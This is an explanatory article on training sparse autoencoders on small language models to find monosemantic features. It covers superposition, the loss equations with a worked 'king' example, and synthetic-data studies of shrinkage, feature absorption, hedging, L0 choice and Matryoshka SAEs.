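# Training sparse autoencoders on small language models to find features that stand for one concept

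## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what "monosemantic" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal state of another neural network, usually a language model. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. The language model's own units often respond to several things at once, so researchers hope that each part will respond to one recognisable thing in the text, such as the word "king" or the idea of royalty. Whether the parts do this depends on how researchers train the SAE and what they count as "one thing".

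SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the method. Both used very small language models. Cunningham and colleagues built on an interim report by Sharkey and colleagues, who had tried the approach on a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues were exploring it in parallel, as one of several options.

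### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model computes lists of numbers called activations. It uses the last of these lists to compute a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item as a possible next token.

Most SAEs in this literature work on activations from either the residual stream or a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back. An MLP layer treats each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The other kind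 of layer, attention, moves information between positions.

Neurons are an obvious place to look for meaning because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. There is no similar reason to look at individual coordinates of the residual stream, since rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to a single concept is monosemantic.

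### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. Some neurons therefore have to help represent several concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more properties than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

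This packing causes interference. The five directions overlap, so when one property is present, its neighbours look faintly present too. Packing is still worthwhile when properties are sparse, because rare properties seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out faint signals. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have room for far more properties. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises this as a chain of inequalities: the concepts active at any moment are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons far fewer than the concepts, and the concepts far fewer than the possible patterns of active concepts.

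A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues took this example and their own failed attempts as reasons to stop trying to build monosemantic language models and instead decompose ordinary ones after training.

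Researchers now dispute whether individual neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases. Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

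### The equations, and one pass by hand

If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at a time, then each activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns such a list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it takes an activation vector x and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

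The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b_d, multiplies by a matrix of weights W_e, adds a second offset b_e, and replaces every negative result with zero (this is what ReLU does). The outcome f is a list with one number per hidden unit, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each number by that unit's direction, a column of W_d, and adds everything up to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. A hidden unit together with its direction is a feature. (The literature also uses "feature" for the property in the text that the unit may or may not track; here that property is a concept.)

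Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Since no f is negative, this sum equals the L1 norm, so the term is often called the "L1 penalty". *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a penalty, the network could reconstruct its input without separating anything.

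The network could halve the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every f and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix each direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its direction. Researchers also scale activations and errors differently, so values of λ can't be compared across papers. Bricken and colleagues report a run at 0.004, while Templeton and colleagues used 5.

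In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons, the SAE has three features, and b_d = (1, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "king" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 2: chess text | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| 3: "king" in chess text | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 2) | −9 |

Suppose the token "king" in a chess book produces the activation x = (4, 5). Subtracting b_d leaves (3, 4). The encoder then gives 3 − 4 = −1 for feature 1, −6 + 4 = −2 for feature 2, and 6 + 8 − 9 = 5 for feature 3. ReLU turns these into f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), which is x, so the squared error is zero and the loss is 5λ.

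The SAE could have represented the same activation as 3 units of "king" plus 4 units of chess. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the loss would be 7λ. Because of the penalty, using the combined feature gives a lower loss than using the two separate features.

Now suppose "king" occurs in a history book and produces x = (4, 1). The same steps give f = (3, 0, 0) and again reconstruct x perfectly. The first neuron's activation is 4 in both books, so it doesn't distinguish them, whereas the features do. But feature 1, which anyone looking at the history book would label "king", is 0 for "king" in the chess book.

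The encoder weights in the table differ from the directions because, if they were the same and every encoder offset were zero, all three features would fire on (3, 4) and the reconstruction would overshoot. Bricken and colleagues also saw a difference in trained SAEs, where features with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between the features. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder weights to the directions, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to match the one that defines it.

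### Sparsity, size, fidelity and waste

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the example it is 1. Training penalizes the sum of activations instead of L0 because a plain count has no useful gradient for gradient descent, but papers usually report L0. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had an L0 below 300, out of at least a million features.

Dictionary size is the number of features in the SAE. The expansion factor is the dictionary size divided by the dimension of the activations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, so their expansion factors ranged from 1 to 256. Dictionary size and λ are the two main settings a researcher chooses, and they strongly affect how broad or narrow the features are.

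Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the reconstruction x̂ takes the place of the real activation x:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each L is the language model's prediction loss, measured with the activations set to zero, replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, or left untouched. If these three losses were 4.00, 3.21 and 3.00, the SAE would recover 79%. Bricken and colleagues report that share for their main dictionary of 4,096 features, and 94.5% for their largest, which has 131,072 features.

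Loss recovered measures how complete the description is, so a high score is possible even when nobody understands the features. Lowering λ raises the score but lets more features fire at once. Bricken and colleagues also warn that some polysemanticity may go unnoticed in the weak activations that contribute to the score.

A dead feature is one that no longer activates on any data. Researchers can only check a finite sample, so the count depends on the sample size. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million, and the researchers could interpret almost none of these rarely active features. Templeton and colleagues checked 10 million tokens and found that about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in one of 4 million, and 65% in one of 34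 million.

### Three features that could all be labelled "king"

Suppose an SAE contains a feature whose strongest examples all show the word "king". It could be any of three things.

A single-token feature fires on one vocabulary item and its close variants, wherever they occur. A token-in-context feature fires on the token only in a certain kind of text, such as writing about chess. A concept feature fires on many different tokens that share a meaning, so a royalty feature would respond to "queen", "throne" and "monarch" as well. In idealised form they would behave like this:

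| Text | Single-token: "king" | Token-in-context: "king" in chess | Concept: royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king signed the treaty. | fires on "king" | silent | fires on "king" |
| White moves the king to g1. | fires on "king" | fires on "king" | debatable |
| Stephen King has a new novel. | fires on "King" | silent | silent |
| The queen gave up her throne. | silent | silent | fires on "queen" and "throne" |

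*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the single-token feature as the endpoint of the range from polysemantic to monosemantic. Such a feature is easy to verify, because anyone can check whether the token was "king". Bricken and colleagues at first thought these features were a bug. Small dictionaries contained many of them, and they seemed pointless, since a model can learn which tokens tend to follow "king" without using MLP neurons. In larger dictionaries, many features for the token " P" (as at the start of "Pattern") in different contexts replaced the single feature for " P", which the researchers took to mean that the single-token feature had combined several narrower ones.

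Token-in-context features are very common. One of the larger dictionaries in the same work had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different sort of text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists more than a dozen features for "the" in one layer of a publicly available SAE. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on some apostrophes and no other tokens. Removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. Other features covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

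Some of these distinctions are easy to justify, such as the one between "die" as a German article and "die" as an English verb or noun. A hundred kinds of "the" are harder to justify, and Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, as in the worked example, is that the penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two general ones, so the SAE may be combining "the" and "physics" when the language model represents them separately. The second is that the language model itself uses the combination. With separate representations, it could only add its predictions for words that follow "the" to its predictions for words common in physics, whereas a combined representation allows a sharper prediction. Some evidence favours the second explanation, because their feature for "the" in abstract algebra raised the scores of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and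 field theory raised those of "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Bricken and colleagues believe the second explanation holds at least to some extent. They leave the first open, and add that if it is right, better training methods may recover the more general features.

The clearest early examples of concept features came from a large model. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although they trained the SAE only on text. Elhage and colleagues cite a well-known finding about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". This suggests that royalty can be a direction, but an SAE may not learn a feature for it.

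All three kinds can fairly be called monosemantic. Cunningham and colleagues define the ideal as a feature that activates only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature, and "the token king", "king in chess text" and "royalty" would each meet that definition. It rules out a union of unrelated things, such as cat faces or car fronts, but allows a combination such as "king" and chess, however narrow. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of a feature and were not fully content with any, so the vagueness goes back to the start of the field.

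Whether a feature is a good detector depends on the concept it is meant to detect. A single-token feature for "king" detects that token perfectly, but it detects royalty poorly because it fires on "Stephen King" (low specificity) and misses every queen (low sensitivity). Specificity and sensitivity can therefore be measured only after someone has chosen the target concept. The "king" feature may be enough for a researcher who wants to edit how a model handles one word, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model has an idea of monarchy.

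A feature labelled with a concept may respond only to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each top-ranked feature's total activation fell on 30 tokens. The share exceeded half for between 30% and 78% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. This measure is only suggestive, because a feature that does stand for royalty might also activate mostly on thirty words for kings, queens and crowns. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking text where the word appears without the concept, such as the name "Stephen King".

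### Why researchers use small models

Bricken and colleagues give three reasons for choosing a one-layer transformer. First, a small model probably has fewer concepts to find, so a small dictionary might cover them, and small dictionaries take little compute to train, which lets researchers try many settings. Second, they could train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more text than its size called for, which they hoped would make its representations cleaner. Third, a feature's effect on the output is easy to trace. Because there are no later layers, the feature adds to or subtracts from the logits almost in proportion to its activation.

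The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Bricken and colleagues kept finding new and rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, even at 256 features per neuron. They concluded that they had not found all the features in a layer of 512 neurons.

These are the small models that come up most often:

| Model | Layers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues | 1 | 512 MLP neurons; residual stream of 128 |
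| GELU-1L, an open model that Neel Nanda used to replicate their work | 1 | 2,048 MLP neurons |
| TinyStories models, trained on simple children's stories | 1 to 8 | about 1 million to 33 million parameters |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 70 million parameters; residual stream of 512 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million parameters; residual stream of 768 |

Results from the models at the top of this table may not hold for those at the bottom, let alone for current models. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are more likely to be directions in a one-layer model than in a deeper network, because the path from features to output is nearly linear. Depth probably also affects which of the three "king" features exist. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there, and a one-layer model has no equivalent location.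 If an SAE on such a model yields "king" and "king in chess text" but nothing for royalty, the cause may be the training recipe, or the model may not represent that concept.

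## Experiments on synthetic data: what the sparsity penalty and dictionary size do when the right answer is known

Synthetic data lets researchers check an SAE's features against the right answer, which they can't do with a language model because nobody has a complete list of its concepts. They invent a set of concepts, give each one a direction, add a few directions together to make each artificial activation, and train an SAE on the results. If the method works, the SAE's features should match the original directions.

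### The first recovery test

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran this test in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, so there were twice as many concepts as dimensions. Each artificial activation contained five concepts on average, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

They scored recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. For each true direction F_g, they found the most similar direction D_j in the SAE's dictionary, then averaged over all G true directions. The result is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

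$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j \cos(D_j, F_g)$$

With a dictionary of 512 features, recovery was good when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 on their scale. Too few features fired when λ was higher, and when it was lower the SAE could reconstruct its input well even though its features pointed in the wrong directions. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many features as there were concepts recovered nearly all of them, although the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew, and larger dictionaries needed a larger λ.

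The true feature directions in a language model aren't known, so the researchers looked for signs of good settings that they could check without them. One was the absence of dead features, which almost never appeared in the synthetic test unless the dictionary or λ was too large. They also looked at where the losses stayed flat as λ rose, and at whether separately trained dictionaries agreed.

These signs were hard to interpret on a real model. When the researchers trained SAEs on MLP activations from a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters, even a dictionary of 102,400 features had no dead ones, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly. They then tried a tiny model with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons per MLP layer, and the results looked much more like the synthetic ones. They estimated the layer they studied had between 512 and 1,024 features, about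 600 of them easy to label, including one that fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They called these numbers very tentative, and suspected the mismatch on the larger model arose because they had severely undertrained its SAEs.

MMCS also ignores every feature that isn't the closest match to some concept, so a dictionary with 512 correct features and thousands of meaningless ones would get a perfect score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two newer scores. One pairs each feature with at most one true direction before averaging the similarities. The other is an F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity to measure whether a feature fires at the right times. This matters because a feature can point in exactly the right direction and still fail to fire when its concept is present.

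### Shrinkage

The simplest distortion from the L1 penalty affects how strongly features fire. Suppose a feature points in exactly the right direction, its concept is present with strength a, and the feature's activation is f. The loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives −2(a − f) + λ = 0, so the best activation is

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.1 disappears. This is called shrinkage. Because it subtracts a fixed amount, it distorts weak activations the most. A smaller λ reduces it, but also lets more features fire.

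Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on GELU-1L and found that it worsened as λ rose (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). Scaling the activations back up afterwards is only a partial fix, because the penalty can also distort the directions.

A standard encoder determines both whether a feature fires and how strongly. The gated SAE addresses shrinkage by giving these jobs to separate parts of the encoder and applying the sparsity penalty only to the part that determines whether a feature fires. This removed the shrinkage on GELU-1L, and across the models tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

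Other designs achieve the same thing more simply. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 1 stays at 1 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0. The sparsity penalty usually depends on whether a feature is active and hardly at all on how strongly, so it does little to shrink activations. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch, so tokens use K features on average, but each can use more or fewer.

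Shrinkage can make a feature miss faint instances of its concept, but it doesn't make the feature respond to a different concept. Absorption is more serious, and these designs don't prevent it.

### Absorption

Suppose a language model represents royalty with a direction p and "queen" with a direction c. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. In this simplified example, "throne" produces the activation p, and "queen" produces p + c because every queen is royal.

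The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On "queen", both features fire with strength 1, so the reconstruction is perfect and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

The "queen" feature could instead have the direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. If this feature fires alone on "queen" with strength √2, it contributes √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one feature is active and the penalty is √2λ, about 1.41λ.

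This works only if the royalty feature does not activate on "queen". Encoder weights of p − c meet this condition because they give (p − c)·p = 1 on "throne" and (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "queen".

| Text | Natural dictionary: royalty, "queen" | Absorbing dictionary: royalty, "queen" |
|---|---|---|
| "throne" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "queen" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Penalty on "queen" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

In the absorbing dictionary, the royalty feature's direction is still exactly p. The feature fires only on royal mentions, so its specificity is perfect, and anyone reading its strongest examples would label it "royalty". But it misses every queen, so if queens made up a fifth of royal mentions, its sensitivity would be 80%.

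An SAE can also reach full absorption gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The royalty feature has encoder weights p − δc, and the "queen" feature has a direction proportional to c + δp. On "queen", the activations add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss for any λ above zero.

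In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and proved a similar result. They let directions have a length greater than one, so in their version the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1. They also trained SAEs with four features on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one concept (the child) occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. The other two concepts, which remained independent, were unaffected.

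Absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, a single merged feature could no longer reproduce every mixture of parent and child, so the parent's feature fired weakly as a correction. It fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. Absorption can therefore occur even when the child doesn't always imply the parent, which matters because the word "queen" sometimes refers to a chess piece or a rock band.

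The same paper reports absorption in real language models, using a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, one feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A different feature fires on "short" and its variants. This second feature's direction has only a small component along "starts with S", but the feature fires about five times as strongly as the general one does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect. So the information that "short" starts with S was passing through a feature that anyone would have labelled "short".

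Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on the smaller Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it.

### Dictionaries with too many features, or too few

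Absorption requires one concept to imply another, or nearly so. But when a dictionary has more features than there are concepts, even independent concepts can end up in a merged feature. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up from the same group, reports an SAE with eight features trained on four independent concepts, each present in 20% of inputs. Ideally, four features would match the concepts and the other four would die. Two of the extra features did die, but a third became a duplicate and the fourth fired when two of the concepts happened to occur together. This merged feature arises from the same arithmetic as in the example of royalty and "queen".

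The SAE learned a combined feature even though the concepts in the data were unrelated. Finding a combined feature in a real SAE, such as the disputed "king" feature in chess text, therefore isn't evidence that the language model represents the combination. This result seems to conflict with the 2022 test, where dictionaries eight times too large did well. Two differences probably explain this. In the 2022 data, only 5 of 512 concepts were present at a time, so any particular pair rarely occurred together and a feature for it would have barely reduced the sparsity penalty. Combined features also wouldn't have affected the MMCS score.

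Tying the encoder weights to the directions, as Cunningham and colleagues did, prevents this problem in the toy data because a tied feature can't point along p while its encoder subtracts c. In *Broken Latents*, a tied SAE with eight features recovered the four concepts exactly, and tied SAEs with spare features also handled parents and children correctly. But tied SAEs failed when they had fewer features than concepts, and the researchers still found mixed features when they trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

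With too few features, the distortion comes from the reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one feature, royalty occurs alone in 30% of inputs, and royalty and "queen" occur together in 10%. A feature pointing along p reconstructs the first kind of input perfectly and misses c in the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Now rotate the feature by an angle θ from p towards c, using the same direction for encoding and decoding. The average error becomes

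$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is lowest at about 17°, where the error is 0.07. The best single feature for reconstruction is therefore mostly royalty with some "queen" mixed in.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing of concepts hedging. They trained one-feature SAEs on data with two concepts and varied how the concepts were related. If the concepts were independent, the feature matched the more common one. If one implied the other, the feature also contained some of the second concept, and raising λ didn't remove it. If they merely tended to occur together, a high enough λ removed the mixing. If they tended not to occur together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, which raising λ didn't remove either. An SAE with one feature per concept separated the merely correlated concepts.

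| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | larger | smaller |
| Relation between concepts | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Royalty feature on "queen" | Silent or weak | Fires more strongly than on other royal words |

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained traces of the missing concepts, those traces should move into the new features, so they measured how far the old features' directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 features and below, but every dictionary had some.

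A researcher therefore can't avoid both problems by changing the dictionary size. A small dictionary may contain a single broad royalty feature that looks more like a concept than the narrow features in a large one. But that feature's direction is likely to include components of other concepts that tend to occur with royalty.

### An L0 that is too low or too high

Limiting how many features can fire at once has a similar effect to limiting the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) illustrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five artificial concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized a second SAE with the correct features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its features moved away from the correct directions, and the features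 for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative.

This happens for much the same reason as hedging. If two concepts are present and only one feature can fire, that feature reduces the error by including part of the concept that often occurs with its own. Negative correlations are especially worrying because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

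A larger test had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every feature was distorted. At 18, many features were still correct, but others mixed concepts. This mixing may occur because, when more features fire than there are concepts present, many sets of skewed directions can reconstruct the input as well as the correct ones.

The same test shows why reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, which here would make the correct dictionary look much worse than the wrong one.

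The L0 at the start of training also mattered. The SAE ended with the correct features when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many features stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

To find the right L0 without knowing the true concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing the SAE's features with one another. If many features contain parts of the same concepts, their directions will be more alike. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions:

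$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

Here h is the dictionary size and d_i is the direction of feature i. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. In both, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few features at a time also performed best, across a set of tasks, when L0 was near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

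The measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to have improved while others had become more mixed. In the first-letter tests in *A is for Absorption*, the best scores came at lower L0 values, 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those tests used different SAEs and a much narrower task, and the researchers warned against reading an optimal L0 from them. Neither result shows what L0 would suit a model as small as Pythia-70M.

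### Matryoshka SAEs

If broad features fail to fire in some cases because narrow ones fire instead, one remedy is to train the broad features to reconstruct the input without the narrow ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this by ordering the features and adding up several reconstruction errors. The first error uses only the first block of features, the next uses a longer block that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary.

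In the earlier example, suppose the royalty feature is in the first block and the "queen" feature is in a later one. When the SAE has to reconstruct "queen" from the first block alone, all of p + c is left unexplained if the royalty feature doesn't fire. Firing it removes p from the error, so training now discourages the hole.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a tree of 20 artificial concepts in which each child occurred only with its parent. In a standard SAE, the features for parent concepts did not activate when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent features still activated, and the directions it learned closely matched the true ones.

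They found the same pattern in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Nabeshima's own write-up, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that it fired on some rarer words, including "queen", "aunt" and "doll". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest match often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had features of their own. In a standard SAE with 25,000 features, the closest match fired only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original female-words feature, as well as separate features for individual names.

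The two large SAEs had the same dictionary size and were trained on the same language model, but only one had a general feature for female words. This is good evidence that the training method can determine whether a concept feature appears. Someone who had seen only the standard SAE might have concluded that the language model didn't represent female words as a category.

Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test to compare Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. On TinyStories, Nabeshima found that Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs 0.4 times their size. Some loss in reconstruction quality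 is to be expected, since absorption helps an SAE reconstruct activations efficiently with few features.

A less obvious drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is that the first block is in effect a small dictionary, and small dictionaries hedge. Nabeshima noticed that parent features in the toy data fired slightly more strongly when their children were present, and listed this as an open question. Hedging would explain it, because a royalty direction that includes some of the "queen" direction gives a larger activation on p + c than on p.

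Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the parent's encoder weights, and hedging adds some, so they gave the smaller Matryoshka blocks less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner block a quarter of the full loss weight produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained with a milder reduction did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. But in some toy cases, no single loss weight corrected every feature.

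### Larger synthetic datasets

Most of these experiments used two to fifty concepts, and recent tests with thousands have gone less well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 concepts, with 20 present on average. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the concepts when they were equally common. When some were more common than others, as in language, every design recovered only the most common ones.

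*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic data with more than 16,000 concepts, including hierarchies, correlations and large differences in how often concepts occur. In one test, SAEs with a more elaborate method for selecting features reconstructed the data better by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true concepts. This result is further evidence against treating good reconstruction as a sign of monosemantic features.

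The derivations above describe which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map how recovery gives way to merged features as λ, the dictionary size and the degree of nesting between concepts change. None of the 200 training runs produced either the full dictionary or the merged features that theory predicts. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but used about ten times as many active features as there were true concepts present. Typical features had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true direction.

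These runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so they don't show that absorption is rare. The holes at "short" and "Lily" are direct evidence that it happens in SAEs for language models. But an argument about the lowest loss shows only what the training objective favors, and a particular SAE may contain other errors that the argument doesn't predict.

### What synthetic data leaves out

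Researchers choose the concepts in synthetic data, and the simplest choice is to make them independent, though real concepts rarely are. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* points out that any statement of the form "X is Y", such as "dogs are animals", implies that two concepts occur together. Newer datasets include such relations, but researchers still have to guess how common and how strong they are.

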